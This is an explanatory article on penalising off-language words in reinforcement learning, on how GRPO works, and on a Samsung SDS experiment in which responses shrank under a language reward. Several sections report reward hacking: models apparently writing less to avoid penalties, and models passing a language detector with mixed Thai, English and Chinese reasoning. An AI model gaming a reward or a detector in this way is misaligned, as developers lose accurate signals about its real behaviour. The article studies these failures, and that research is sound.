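# Language penalties in reinforcement learning and the collapse of response length under GRPO

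## Language confusion and how GRPO trains a model

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, sometimes answers a Korean prompt in Korean but mixes in a few Ukrainian words. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Samsung SDS, shows one such response on its first page. Developers can try to remove the stray words with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model writes responses, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For this purpose, the program takes points off any response that contains a foreign word. Under one popular algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), this kind of penalty can teach a model to write shorter responses.

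### How often models mix languages

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, introduced the term language confusion for a model's failure to write in the language its user wants (the target language). Their cases range from a single stray word, through whole lines, to a complete answer in the wrong language. Some mixing is legitimate, because bilingual speakers switch languages on purpose and a Korean answer about programming can hardly avoid Latin letters. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists program code, language lessons, and names such as Python and iPhone among the legitimate cases. Off-language text is the text in other languages that remains after a detector has allowed for these cases, and only this text counts as an error.

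Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark to measure the problem, with about 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. Its monolingual prompts are written in the language expected for the answer, and its cross-lingual prompts ask in English for an answer in another language. The line-level pass rate is the share of responses with no line in the wrong language, and it varied widely among 2024 models. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 46.0% on the monolingual prompts overall and 0% on the Korean ones, mostly because it replied in English. Llama 3.1 scored 99.0% on the monolingual prompts and GPT-4o 98.9%. Cross-lingual prompts were harder, with scores of 81.4% for Llama 3.1 and 92.4% for GPT-4o. The outputs were at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so these figures describe short answers.

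Stray words inside otherwise correct lines need a finer measure, and here the terminology is a trap. For Marchisio and colleagues the "word-level pass rate" is a share of responses: of those that pass the line test, how many also contain no stray word. Choo and colleagues use nearly the same name for a share of words, although they describe their formula as in line with the earlier one. Their two measures are

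$$
\text{word pass rate}=\frac{\text{clean words}}{\text{all words}},\qquad
\text{response pass rate}=\frac{\text{responses with no off-language text}}{\text{all responses}} .
$$

The share of clean words can be much higher than the share of clean responses. Choo and colleagues tested four small open models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese before any corrective training, and on average 99.92% of words were clean but only 96.68% of responses were. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the benchmark's monolingual Korean prompts, the figures were 99.85% and 86.00%. Roughly one bad word in 670 spoiled about one response in seven, though the response figure is imprecise because the test had only 100 prompts. These figures do not count English words as errors. When Choo and colleagues did count them, the average response pass rate fell to 63.27%, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing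 how English was treated.

Large commercial models do better, though not perfectly. On a translation test into languages with non-Latin scripts, Zhang and colleagues found stray Latin text in 0.67% of responses from GPT-5-Chat, 0.35% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.07% from Qwen3-235B-Instruct, all 2025 models. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, can fail much more abruptly. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave eight models mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason and answer in the target language. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered in Bengali 98.1% of the time on the easiest level and 0.5% of the time on the next, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 47.5% to 50.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking showed no such drop in its answers, but it never reasoned in Arabic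 on Arabic problems at any level.

### How a response gets its length

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software usually draws the next token at random from the likeliest candidates. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

$$
\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{|o|}\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,\,o_{<t})
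$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o$ the response, $|o|$ its number of tokens, $o_t$ the token at position $t$ and $o_{<t}$ the response tokens before it. The model with parameters $\theta$ is $\pi_\theta$, known in reinforcement learning as the policy.

A language switch starts at one of these steps. Zhang and colleagues examined positions in Qwen3-8B's output where a token from another language was among the candidates. That token was the most likely candidate 56.74% of the time, so random sampling does not fully explain the errors. A token in the right language was still among the top three in 99.29% of cases.

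Generation stops when the model samples the end token, a special token that closes the response, or when the output reaches a length cap. Like every other token, the end token has a probability at each position. If $h_t$ is that probability at position $t$, the chance that a response runs past $n$ tokens is $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$. If $h$ were the same everywhere, the average length would be $1/h$, and a rise in $h$ from 0.5% to 1% would halve the average from 200 tokens to 100. In real text, $h_t$ is near zero in mid-sentence and high after a closing line. The policy has no separate control for length, so anything that changes the probability of the end token, either directly or by changing the text that leads up to it, also changes the length.

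In reinforcement learning, each token a language model generates is an action, including the token that ends the response. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the common setup, in which the reward arrives only after the last token and every earlier action gets credit for the same total.

### GRPO step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs less computing power. PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops this second model and compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. DeepSeek later used GRPO on a larger scale to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

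For each prompt the current model samples a group of $G$ responses, $o_1,\dots,o_G$. DeepSeek sampled 64 per prompt in the first paper and 16 in the second. A reward function gives each response a score $r_i$, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}
$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's $G$ scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. The advantage is positive if the response scored above the group's mean and negative if it scored below. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to prevent division by zero and notes that conventions for the standard deviation vary. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as does the following example.

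Suppose a model answers one Korean prompt four times, and the reward is +1 for a clean response and −1 for a response with any off-language text. Three responses are clean and the fourth contains two Ukrainian words. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75}\approx 0.87$.

| Response | Off-language text | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | +1 | +0.5 | +0.58 |
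| B | none | +1 | +0.5 | +0.58 |
| C | none | +1 | +0.5 | +0.58 |
| D | two Ukrainian words | −1 | −1.5 | −1.73 |

GRPO then gives every token in a response that response's advantage. If D is 300 tokens long, all 300 get −1.73, the good Korean as well as the Ukrainian. Choo and colleagues object that a method that scores the response as a whole cannot make the offending words less likely without doing the same to the valid text around them. Likewise, A, B and C each finish with an end token that gets +0.58, so the update makes the model more likely to stop where they stopped.

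If all four responses had been clean, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing about language from the group. Such groups become common as a model improves. If groups have 16 responses and every prompt has the same pass rate, about 9% of groups are entirely clean when 86% of responses pass, and about 85% are when 99% pass.

The update itself raises the following objective, in the form that *DeepSeekMath* gives for it:

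$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}J_i(\theta)\Big]
$$

$$
J_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}
$$

$$
\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}
$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled groups, and $J_i$ is response $i$'s contribution. The two sums run over the responses in a group and the tokens in each response, and $1/|o_i|$ divides each response's total by its length. The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ produced the samples, so the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ starts at 1 and measures how far the update has moved the probability of token $t$ in response $i$. The objective grows as the token becomes more likely if $A_i$ is positive, and as it becomes less likely if $A_i$ is negative.

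The clip keeps single steps small. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has dropped by 20%. The clip had no effect in the DeepSeekMath run, because the policy made only one update per batch of samples and the ratio was still 1. The first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used $\varepsilon=10$, which lets a probability grow elevenfold and puts no limit on its fall.

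The last term is the KL penalty, which holds the policy near a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model as it stood before this training. For each token,

$$
D_{i,t}=x-1-\log x,\qquad x=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta,
$$

where both probabilities are those of token $o_{i,t}$ in its context. The expression is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets its weight. PPO-style training usually subtracts the penalty from the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that standard GRPO puts it in the loss instead, and there it leaves the advantages untouched. DeepSeek used $\beta=0.04$ for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops the term altogether.

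"GRPO" refers to a family of formulas more than to a single one. The R1 paper, for example, writes the objective with a single ratio for the whole response and does not divide by $|o_i|$, a difference that can affect response length.

### Reward hacking and three kinds of collapse

A training reward is a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation increases the reward but makes the model worse at what the developers want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the formal definition that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022, in which optimising an imperfect proxy lowers expected performance under the true reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates verbosity with quality. DeepSeek's developers did not use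 learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because they had seen large-scale training exploit them. Fixed rules also have loopholes. For example, a rule that checks only for foreign words gives full marks to a two-word answer written entirely in Korean.

Length collapse is a sharp fall in response length during training that raises the reward but makes the responses less useful. Choo and colleagues saw responses shorten in most of their GRPO runs with a language reward. They suspected reward hacking and used the term "model collapse". Researchers also use "collapse" for other failures of the same kind of training, and searches for the term mostly find those.

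A model trained with GRPO can drift into English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) uses the term "cross-lingual collapse" for when a model reverts to the dominant language of its original training data while its accuracy rises. In the clearest case, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B Instruct with GRPO on school arithmetic in Ukrainian and rewarded only correct answers. The Ukrainian share of its words fell from about 83% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from about 54% to 71%. Reasoning in English solved more problems, so English responses received positive advantages and became more frequent. Adding a language reward prevented this drift and kept the model's responses almost entirely in Ukrainian, with a modest loss of accuracy.

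"Collapse" can also mean a loss of variety. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) used problems with many valid solutions and measured the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions. Training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO or one of two other algorithms lowered this probability in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with a GRPO variant, that number fell to as few as 22. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studies the related "entropy collapse", in which next-token probabilities concentrate on a few candidates, and attributes it mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A model whose solutions vary little can still write correct, full-length responses in the right language.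 GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 of d'Aliberti and colleagues' samples, yet eight attempts at a graph produced an average of 1.16 different colourings.

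## Why and how developers score the language of a response

A reward that depends only on the final answer lets a model write its reasoning in any language. Models trained on such a reward often drift into their strongest language, usually English. Developers add a language reward mainly to stop this drift.

### How correct answers pull a model into English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes a Ukrainian run on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in which the model switched to English and its accuracy jumped during the same stretch of training, roughly between steps 100 and 250. A correctness reward doesn't depend on the language of the response, so it favours English only because English responses are correct more often. In a Korean run with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for example, one response worked out the combined age of two brothers in Korean and another did so in English,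 and both reached 32 and earned the full reward.

Models shift further towards English when they train on harder problems. Trained on GSM8K alone, the Korean model still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 updates. With harder problems added to the training set, the Korean share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on MATH500, a harder test of 500 problems, was 46.7% with the added problems, compared with 27.1% without them.

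The drift also depended on the model and the language. OLMo-2-1B, which learned mostly from English text, wrote at most 14.3% of its words in the target language after training in any of five languages. Llama-3.2-3B kept Chinese and Japanese above 94% but lost Ukrainian, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B kept Ukrainian at 99.3% but lost Thai. The larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed above 90% in Korean and Chinese, the only two languages the researchers tested it in.

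A model can also gain by mixing languages without switching completely. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested successive checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a small reasoning model trained with GRPO, on English problems from MATH500. At the start, a quarter of the responses mixed languages. These scored 0.438 on average, against 0.281 for responses in a single language. At step 800, 73% of responses were mixed, and the scores were 0.681 and 0.441. GRPO makes mixing more likely when mixed responses score higher. At step 1,200 the few remaining single-language responses did slightly better, but by step 1,800 every response was mixed.

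Mixed responses may differ from the others in more than language, so these scores don't prove that the mixing helped. To test this more directly, Li and colleagues blocked English words while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, answered Chinese prompts. The model's accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500 but rose on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues also warn that blocking words may itself harm a model's reasoning.

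Some models keep to the target language even without a language reward. In *AdaMame*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30,000 worked solutions in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They then ran ordinary GRPO on 5,000 problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model's language score in those five languages rose slightly, from 77.6% to 80.1%. Good examples in the target language may therefore remove much of the need for a language reward, at least in a short training run.

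### The forms of language reward

Suppose a Korean response has 300 words, two of which are Ukrainian. A per-response reward gives the whole response one of two scores:

$$
r_{\text{lang}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if the response has no off-language text}\\ b & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad (a>b)
$$

Common choices for $a$ and $b$ are 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or 1 and −1, and the example gets the lower score in each case. If this is the only reward, all three choices have the same effect in GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or change of scale.

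The choice matters once there is also a reward for correctness. *LANG* (2026) uses 1 and 0 and pays a total of 1 only if the language, the format and the answer are all right. A correct answer in English then earns no more than a wrong answer in Korean. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, are stricter. Their method, M-Thinker, uses 0 and −1:

$$
r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the language or the format is wrong}\\ r_{\text{correct}}\,(1+r_{\text{align}}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
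$$

Here $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 or 0. A second language model assigns $r_{\text{align}}$, between 0 and 1, by judging how closely the reasoning matches an English solution to the same problem. Under this rule, a correct answer in English scores −1 and a wrong answer in Korean scores 0.

A per-token penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each of the $n_{\text{off}}$ off-language tokens:

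$$
r_{\text{lang}}=-\lambda\, n_{\text{off}}
$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, and counting each word as one token, the example loses 0.2. Unlike a per-response reward, this form penalizes twenty stray words more than two, but the total penalty can only grow as a response gets longer. DeepSeek, Mistral and the research groups in the table below all chose other forms.

A proportion reward is the share of the text in the target language:

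$$
r_{\text{lang}}=\frac{n_{\text{target}}}{n_{\text{all}}}
$$

The example scores 298/300, or about 0.993. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used this form for R1 and counted the share in tokens. The Ukrainian experiments in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* followed DeepSeek's example but counted the share in words, and gave it a weight of 0.5 alongside a correctness reward of 1.

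The French company Mistral gave its first reasoning models a small bonus for keeping to one language. *Magistral* (2025) reports that early runs without a language reward often produced a mixture of English, Chinese and Russian words. In the final version, a response earns 0.1 for the right format, 0.9 for a correct answer and another 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language. Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and included an instruction in the system prompt to write in the user's language.

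Some newer methods give the bonus only for correct answers. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 1.1 if enough of its lines are in the target language. The required share starts at 10% and rises to 95% as the model learns to meet it. Ki and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer in the right language by a factor that grows from 1.2 to 3 during training, so the model can try several languages early on. They contrast this with the usual design, a yes-or-no language reward with a fixed weight, and list four other 2026 methods (SP3F, TRIT, ExpLang and ReasonXL) that combine GRPO with rewards for accuracy, language and format.

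*Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives accuracy and language equal weight. The following table compares the total reward under seven of these schemes for a response that is in the right format, is entirely in one language, and incurs no other penalties.

| Scheme | Form of language reward | Correct, target language | Correct, English | Wrong, target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
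| *Magistral* | small bonus | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* | proportion | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | per-response, half the total | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues (M-Thinker) | per-response, 0 or −1 | 1.0 to 2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| *LANG* | per-response, 1 or 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | small bonus for correct answers | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
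| Ki and colleagues | growing multiplier for correct answers | 1.2 to 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last two columns show how the schemes rank accuracy against language. Mistral's reward is much higher for a correct answer in English than for a wrong one in the user's language, while M-Thinker's is higher for the wrong answer in the user's language.

### How a program decides what language a word is in

Each of these rewards needs a detector, and the simplest detectors check the script. The detector in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* removes formulas, splits the text into words and checks which Unicode range each character belongs to. Hangul characters count as Korean, Cyrillic as Ukrainian and Latin letters as English. The method works on single words, so it can find two Ukrainian words in a long Korean response. But it can't distinguish Ukrainian from Russian or French from English,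 and it can confuse Japanese with Chinese because they share many characters.

Statistical identifiers estimate the most likely language of a passage from its letter patterns. They can distinguish French from English, but a single word is often too short for them to classify reliably. Mistral applied one called fastText separately to the problem, the reasoning and the answer. M-Thinker uses another, langdetect, and accepts a text only if it detects exactly one language. Ki and colleagues use a third, Lingua, during training. For evaluation they prefer a measure that combines line-level and word-level checks, because a response given a single label can still contain a good deal of mixing.

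Wang and colleagues score individual lines, a unit between these levels. They run langdetect on each line and compute the share of lines in the target language, leaving out lines that contain only mathematics. Langdetect usually has more text to work with in a line than in a word, and one English line in a long solution still lowers the score.

A detector first has to set aside text that belongs to no particular language. Mistral strips formulas and code blocks. For Chinese and English, Li and colleagues also discard digits, Greek letters, function names such as "sin" and "cos", single letters, and runs of two or three capitals, which usually name points in a geometry problem. Without such rules, a model would lose reward for writing "triangle ABC" in a Chinese proof. If the rules discard too much, the detector misses real English words.

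Ordinary English words in target-language responses are the hardest to score. The script detector in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* counts them as English, and many responses contained them. One Korean solution to a problem about a lemon tree has English headings such as "Initial Investment" and "Annual Revenue" over Korean sentences. Other responses keep the names of algorithms in Latin letters. Both lower a proportion reward, even though a user may not mind either.

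Suppose the 300-word Korean example also contains 12 English technical terms. If English counts as an error, the share of clean words is 286/300, or 95.3%. If the detector ignores English words (286/288) or accepts them as clean (298/300), the share is 99.3%. The difference is larger under a per-response reward, because the 12 terms alone would fail the response if English counts as an error. Treating English as neutral makes sense when the problem is a few stray words in a third language, but it doesn't penalize a drift into English, since a response written entirely in English would pass.

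### What language rewards achieve and what they cost

In the Ukrainian experiment, the proportion reward raised the share of Ukrainian words at the end of training from 0.3% to 81.6% but lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 62.5%. The loss of accuracy was much smaller where the model had drifted less. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, trained on Korean GSM8K, scored 31.0% on a Korean test of general knowledge with a language reward and 31.5% without one. The reward raised the Korean share of its words on that test from 71.6% to 75.2%.

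M-Thinker reports a sharper tradeoff between accuracy and responding in the right language. Zhang and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward on MMATH, a benchmark of 374 competition problems in ten languages. Without the reward, the model answered 50.2% of problems correctly in the five training languages but never stayed in the right language. With it, 99.2% of responses were in the right language but only 35.6% were correct. A second round of training raised accuracy to 42.7%, and the model still responded in the right language.

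Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on German problems and found a loss of accuracy similar in size to the Ukrainian one. Adding a language reward and an instruction to stay in the language of the question raised the model's language consistency on German questions from 0% to 99.9%, but its average accuracy over six languages fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. The reward may not explain the whole loss, because the instruction alone gave a model trained on Chinese problems 99.6% consistency and lowered its accuracy from 61.3% to 53.7%.

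Others report smaller drops in performance. Mistral's developers say the bonus and the translated problems maintained performance on reasoning tasks. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava et al., 2026) found that rewarding English reasoning beat rewarding reasoning in the prompt's language by only 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Dobler and colleagues compared two language rewards after long training in each language, whereas the studies that found larger drops in performance compared a language reward with none. The studies also used different models, languages and tests. Mistral translated into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, which all have plenty of text to learn from, while Ukrainian and Thai have less.

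The size of the reward also matters, and studies disagree on whether a bonus like Mistral's is large enough. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of it on their own models, giving 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right language in 0% of its responses across the five training languages. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 76.0%, with more than 90% in four languages and 0% in Korean. But when Wang and colleagues added a 0.1 bonus to GRPO on two Qwen3 models, the smaller model wrote an average of 93% of lines in the target language and the larger model 98%.

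Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. Let $p_E$ be the chance of a correct answer when the model reasons in English, and $p_T$ the chance when it reasons in the target language. With rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the target language earns more on average only if

$$
0.9\,p_T+0.1>0.9\,p_E,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p_E-p_T<0.11 .
$$

A bonus of 0.1 is therefore worth about 11 points of accuracy, so a model that would lose more than that by leaving English gets a higher reward by staying in it. Test results give a rough idea of the real gap. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model trained only on correctness beat the first-round M-Thinker by 14 points at the smaller size and 9 at the larger. For Korean at the larger size, the gap was 13 points. The Qwen3 models lost only about 6 and 8 points on average with the bonus. The rule is only approximate, because the larger model adopted Japanese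 despite a gap of 12 points. The starting points also differed, because the Qwen3 models had already been trained on 50,000 worked solutions in the target languages, compared with about 20,000 for M-Thinker.

The same arithmetic explains why M-Thinker's harsher reward works at both model sizes. A response in the wrong language always scores −1, and one in the right language and format scores at least 0, so the reward favors avoiding English no matter how much accuracy the model loses by doing so.

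Raising the language requirement gradually may avoid most of the loss in accuracy. With their rising threshold, Wang and colleagues got 97% to 98% of lines into the target language on MMATH. The smaller model's average accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 32.9% when only correctness was rewarded, and the larger model lost about 2 points. When they replaced the threshold with a bonus proportional to the share of target-language lines, the model changed language faster but solved fewer problems. Their method also starts from different examples, English solutions with 30% of the lines translated, so the threshold may not be the only reason it did better than the plain bonus.

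The effect of DeepSeek's language reward is less clear. DeepSeek trained R1 with the reward and its predecessor R1-Zero without it, and reported that R1-Zero mixed languages. But in Li and colleagues' tests on Chinese problems, R1 mixed languages in 27.1% of cases and R1-Zero in only 10.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because they always chose the most likely token when generating responses.

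### Passing the detector without changing language

A model can also earn a language reward without shortening its response if the detector misclassifies mixed-language text. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with M-Thinker's rewards and then read some of the responses. One problem, written in Thai, was to find the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 has a terminating decimal. The model reached the right answer, but its reasoning switched between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a line. A Thai reader could hardly follow it, but langdetect rated the text as more than 99.99% likely to be Thai.

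Wang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of two rewards. M-Thinker's judge model rewards reasoning that resembles an English solution, and its language check rewards text that langdetect accepts. A model can earn both rewards by reasoning largely in English or Chinese and adding enough Thai to pass the check. The plain 0.1 bonus also used a single verdict for the whole response, but without the judge's reward, models mostly reasoned in the target language.

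When Wang and colleagues counted only correct responses with at least 80% of their lines in the target language, M-Thinker scored 38.2% on MMATH and the model trained with the plain bonus scored 31.6%. When they required 95% of lines, M-Thinker fell to 22.9% and the other model only to 27.2%. Many of M-Thinker's correct responses therefore had between 5% and 20% of their lines in another language.

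These were retrained models, but M-Thinker's own released 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoints also did badly on Ki and colleagues' stricter line-and-word test. On school mathematics problems in the five training languages, the checkpoints scored 0.3% and 0.1%, while Zhang and colleagues had reported more than 99% with langdetect. The benchmarks and the measures both differ, so mixed-language reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Still, the model M-Thinker started from scored 51.9% on the line-and-word test.

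Checking each line separately makes this trick harder, though a model could still put its English into one very long line. Wang and colleagues checked their own method for this. The longest line in a French response averaged 223 tokens, up from 184 under the plain bonus. But when they had DeepSeek-V3 inspect the longest lines in all five languages, it found mixed languages in at most 1.6% of them.

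## The experiment in which responses shrank

The most direct evidence that a language reward can shorten responses under GRPO comes from a side experiment by Choo and colleagues. They ran GRPO as a possible comparison for their own method, TLPO, which corrects only the tokens where a wrong language begins. They dropped GRPO from the comparison when the responses got shorter. Their paper, published at ACL in July 2026, covers the run in one footnote, a short appendix and one figure.

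### The reward and the training prompts

The four models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ministral-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-8B. Choo and colleagues fine-tuned them on Bactrian-X, a collection of instructions with 67,017 training prompts in each of the four target languages. They removed every prompt that contained characters from outside the target language, since such prompts might be translation requests. This left between 62,679 (Korean) and 65,907 (Arabic) prompts per language.

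The experiment used TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face, to train the models. A response earned +1 if it had no off-language text and −1 if it had any, and English counted as neutral. The reward did not depend on whether the response was correct, helpful or complete.

The detector seems to have worked well. It was a script check with exceptions for text such as units, web addresses and capitalised names. Choo and colleagues inspected 10,937 cases it flagged and found nine mistakes, so false alarms are unlikely to have caused the shortening.

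### What happened to each model

Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B began writing much shorter responses as soon as training started. Gemma-3-4B's responses shrank to about three quarters of their initial length, and Qwen3-8B's stayed about the same length. The footnote mentions only a "progressive reduction in response length" and omits the exception, Qwen3-8B. Apart from the fraction for Gemma, the written account has no figures for length.

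The figure plots reward beside length for each model, but Choo and colleagues comment only on the length. Their tests of the untrained models give a rough idea of where the reward should have started. If a share $p$ of responses is clean, the average reward is

$$
p\cdot(+1)+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1 .
$$

Before training, 95.95% of Llama's test responses were clean, which corresponds to an average reward of 0.92. For Ministral, the figures were 98.22% and 0.96. If the training prompts were about as hard as the tests, Llama's average reward could rise by at most 0.08 and Ministral's by at most 0.04, so both models' responses lost much of their length for a very small possible improvement.

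### The authors' explanation

Choo and colleagues think the models exploited the reward by writing less, which "effectively minimizes the accumulation of negative rewards". This is a plausible reading of the curves, but they did not test it. Their wording also fits a per-token penalty better than the per-response reward they used.

The reward rises whether a model learns to avoid foreign words or only writes less, so a rising reward can't be used to tell which happened. Two measures that Choo and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper could help. If a model only wrote less, its share of clean responses would go up while its share of clean words hardly changed. They report neither measure for the models trained with GRPO.

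The main results omit GRPO for all four models, including Qwen3-8B, whose responses had not shortened. It's reasonable not to compare a new method with a broken baseline, but Qwen3-8B may have offered a fair comparison. Without its GRPO scores, readers can't tell whether GRPO reduced the model's language confusion.

### Missing settings and measurements

The appendix on training settings covers only TLPO, which ran for one pass through the data with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and batches of eight prompts. Choo and colleagues do not say whether GRPO used the same values, and they give no group size, KL weight, length cap or number of training runs for it. Any record of these settings would have to be in the code repository the paper links to.

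Their use of TRL isn't enough to determine the missing settings, because the library's defaults have changed. The table compares the defaults in version 0.14.0, as described in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, with those in the development version that Hugging Face documented after release 1.6.0.

| Default setting | Version 0.14.0 | Development version after 1.6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight $\beta$ | 0.04 | 0 |
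| Averaging of the loss | within each response, then over responses | over all tokens in the batch |
| Responses per group | 8 | 8 |
| Length cap | 256 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Sampling temperature | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

The first two rows matter most for length. *DAPO*, a variant of GRPO, introduced the averaging over all tokens that the newer version uses. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that GRPO typically produced shorter responses than DAPO, especially with a small KL weight. Hugging Face now advises against the older averaging because of its length bias. The Samsung run could have used either kind of averaging, with or without a KL penalty, so we can't tell how much of the shortening came from the reward and how much from the settings.

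The written account doesn't name the target language either, and the language matters a lot for Llama. Before training, 8.98% of its Korean test responses contained off-language text, compared with only 0.27% of its Chinese ones. With groups of eight and the same error rate on every prompt, about 53% of the Korean groups would include at least one confused response, compared with about 2% of the Chinese groups. Only groups with a confused response provide a training signal about language, so a sharp fall at the very start is much easier to explain if the target language was Korean.

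Choo and colleagues also report no quality scores for the models trained with GRPO, though they gave the models trained with other methods ten accuracy tests, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. We therefore know that responses became shorter, but not whether they became less useful. Llama's and Ministral's probably did if they became very short, while Gemma's may have lost little more than padding.

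Choo and colleagues ran no other reinforcement learning algorithm with the same reward, so the experiment can't show that GRPO in particular was the cause. The nearest comparison is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses collected beforehand. For DPO, they sampled 16 responses per prompt and paired a clean one with a confused one, so the preference was much the same as in the GRPO run. DPO lowered the average accuracy of Llama, Ministral and Gemma by less than 0.4 percentage points each. So training these models to prefer clean responses doesn't necessarily ruin them. But DPO differs from GRPO in several ways, and the paper doesn't report response lengths for it.

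### Why Qwen3-8B held steady

The tests before training don't support the idea that Qwen3-8B made fewer language errors and so had less to gain from shorter responses. The following table gives the share of responses with off-language text, averaged over five test sets, with English treated as neutral.

| Model | Length under GRPO | All four languages | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
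| Llama-3.1-8B | fell sharply | 4.05% | 0.27% | 6.55% | 8.98% | 0.40% |
| Ministral-8B | fell sharply | 1.78% | 0.36% | 4.15% | 1.99% | 0.59% |
| Gemma-3-4B | fell to about ¾ | 4.41% | 4.02% | 5.33% | 3.28% | 5.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | steady | 3.03% | 0.98% | 5.03% | 4.43% | 1.68% |

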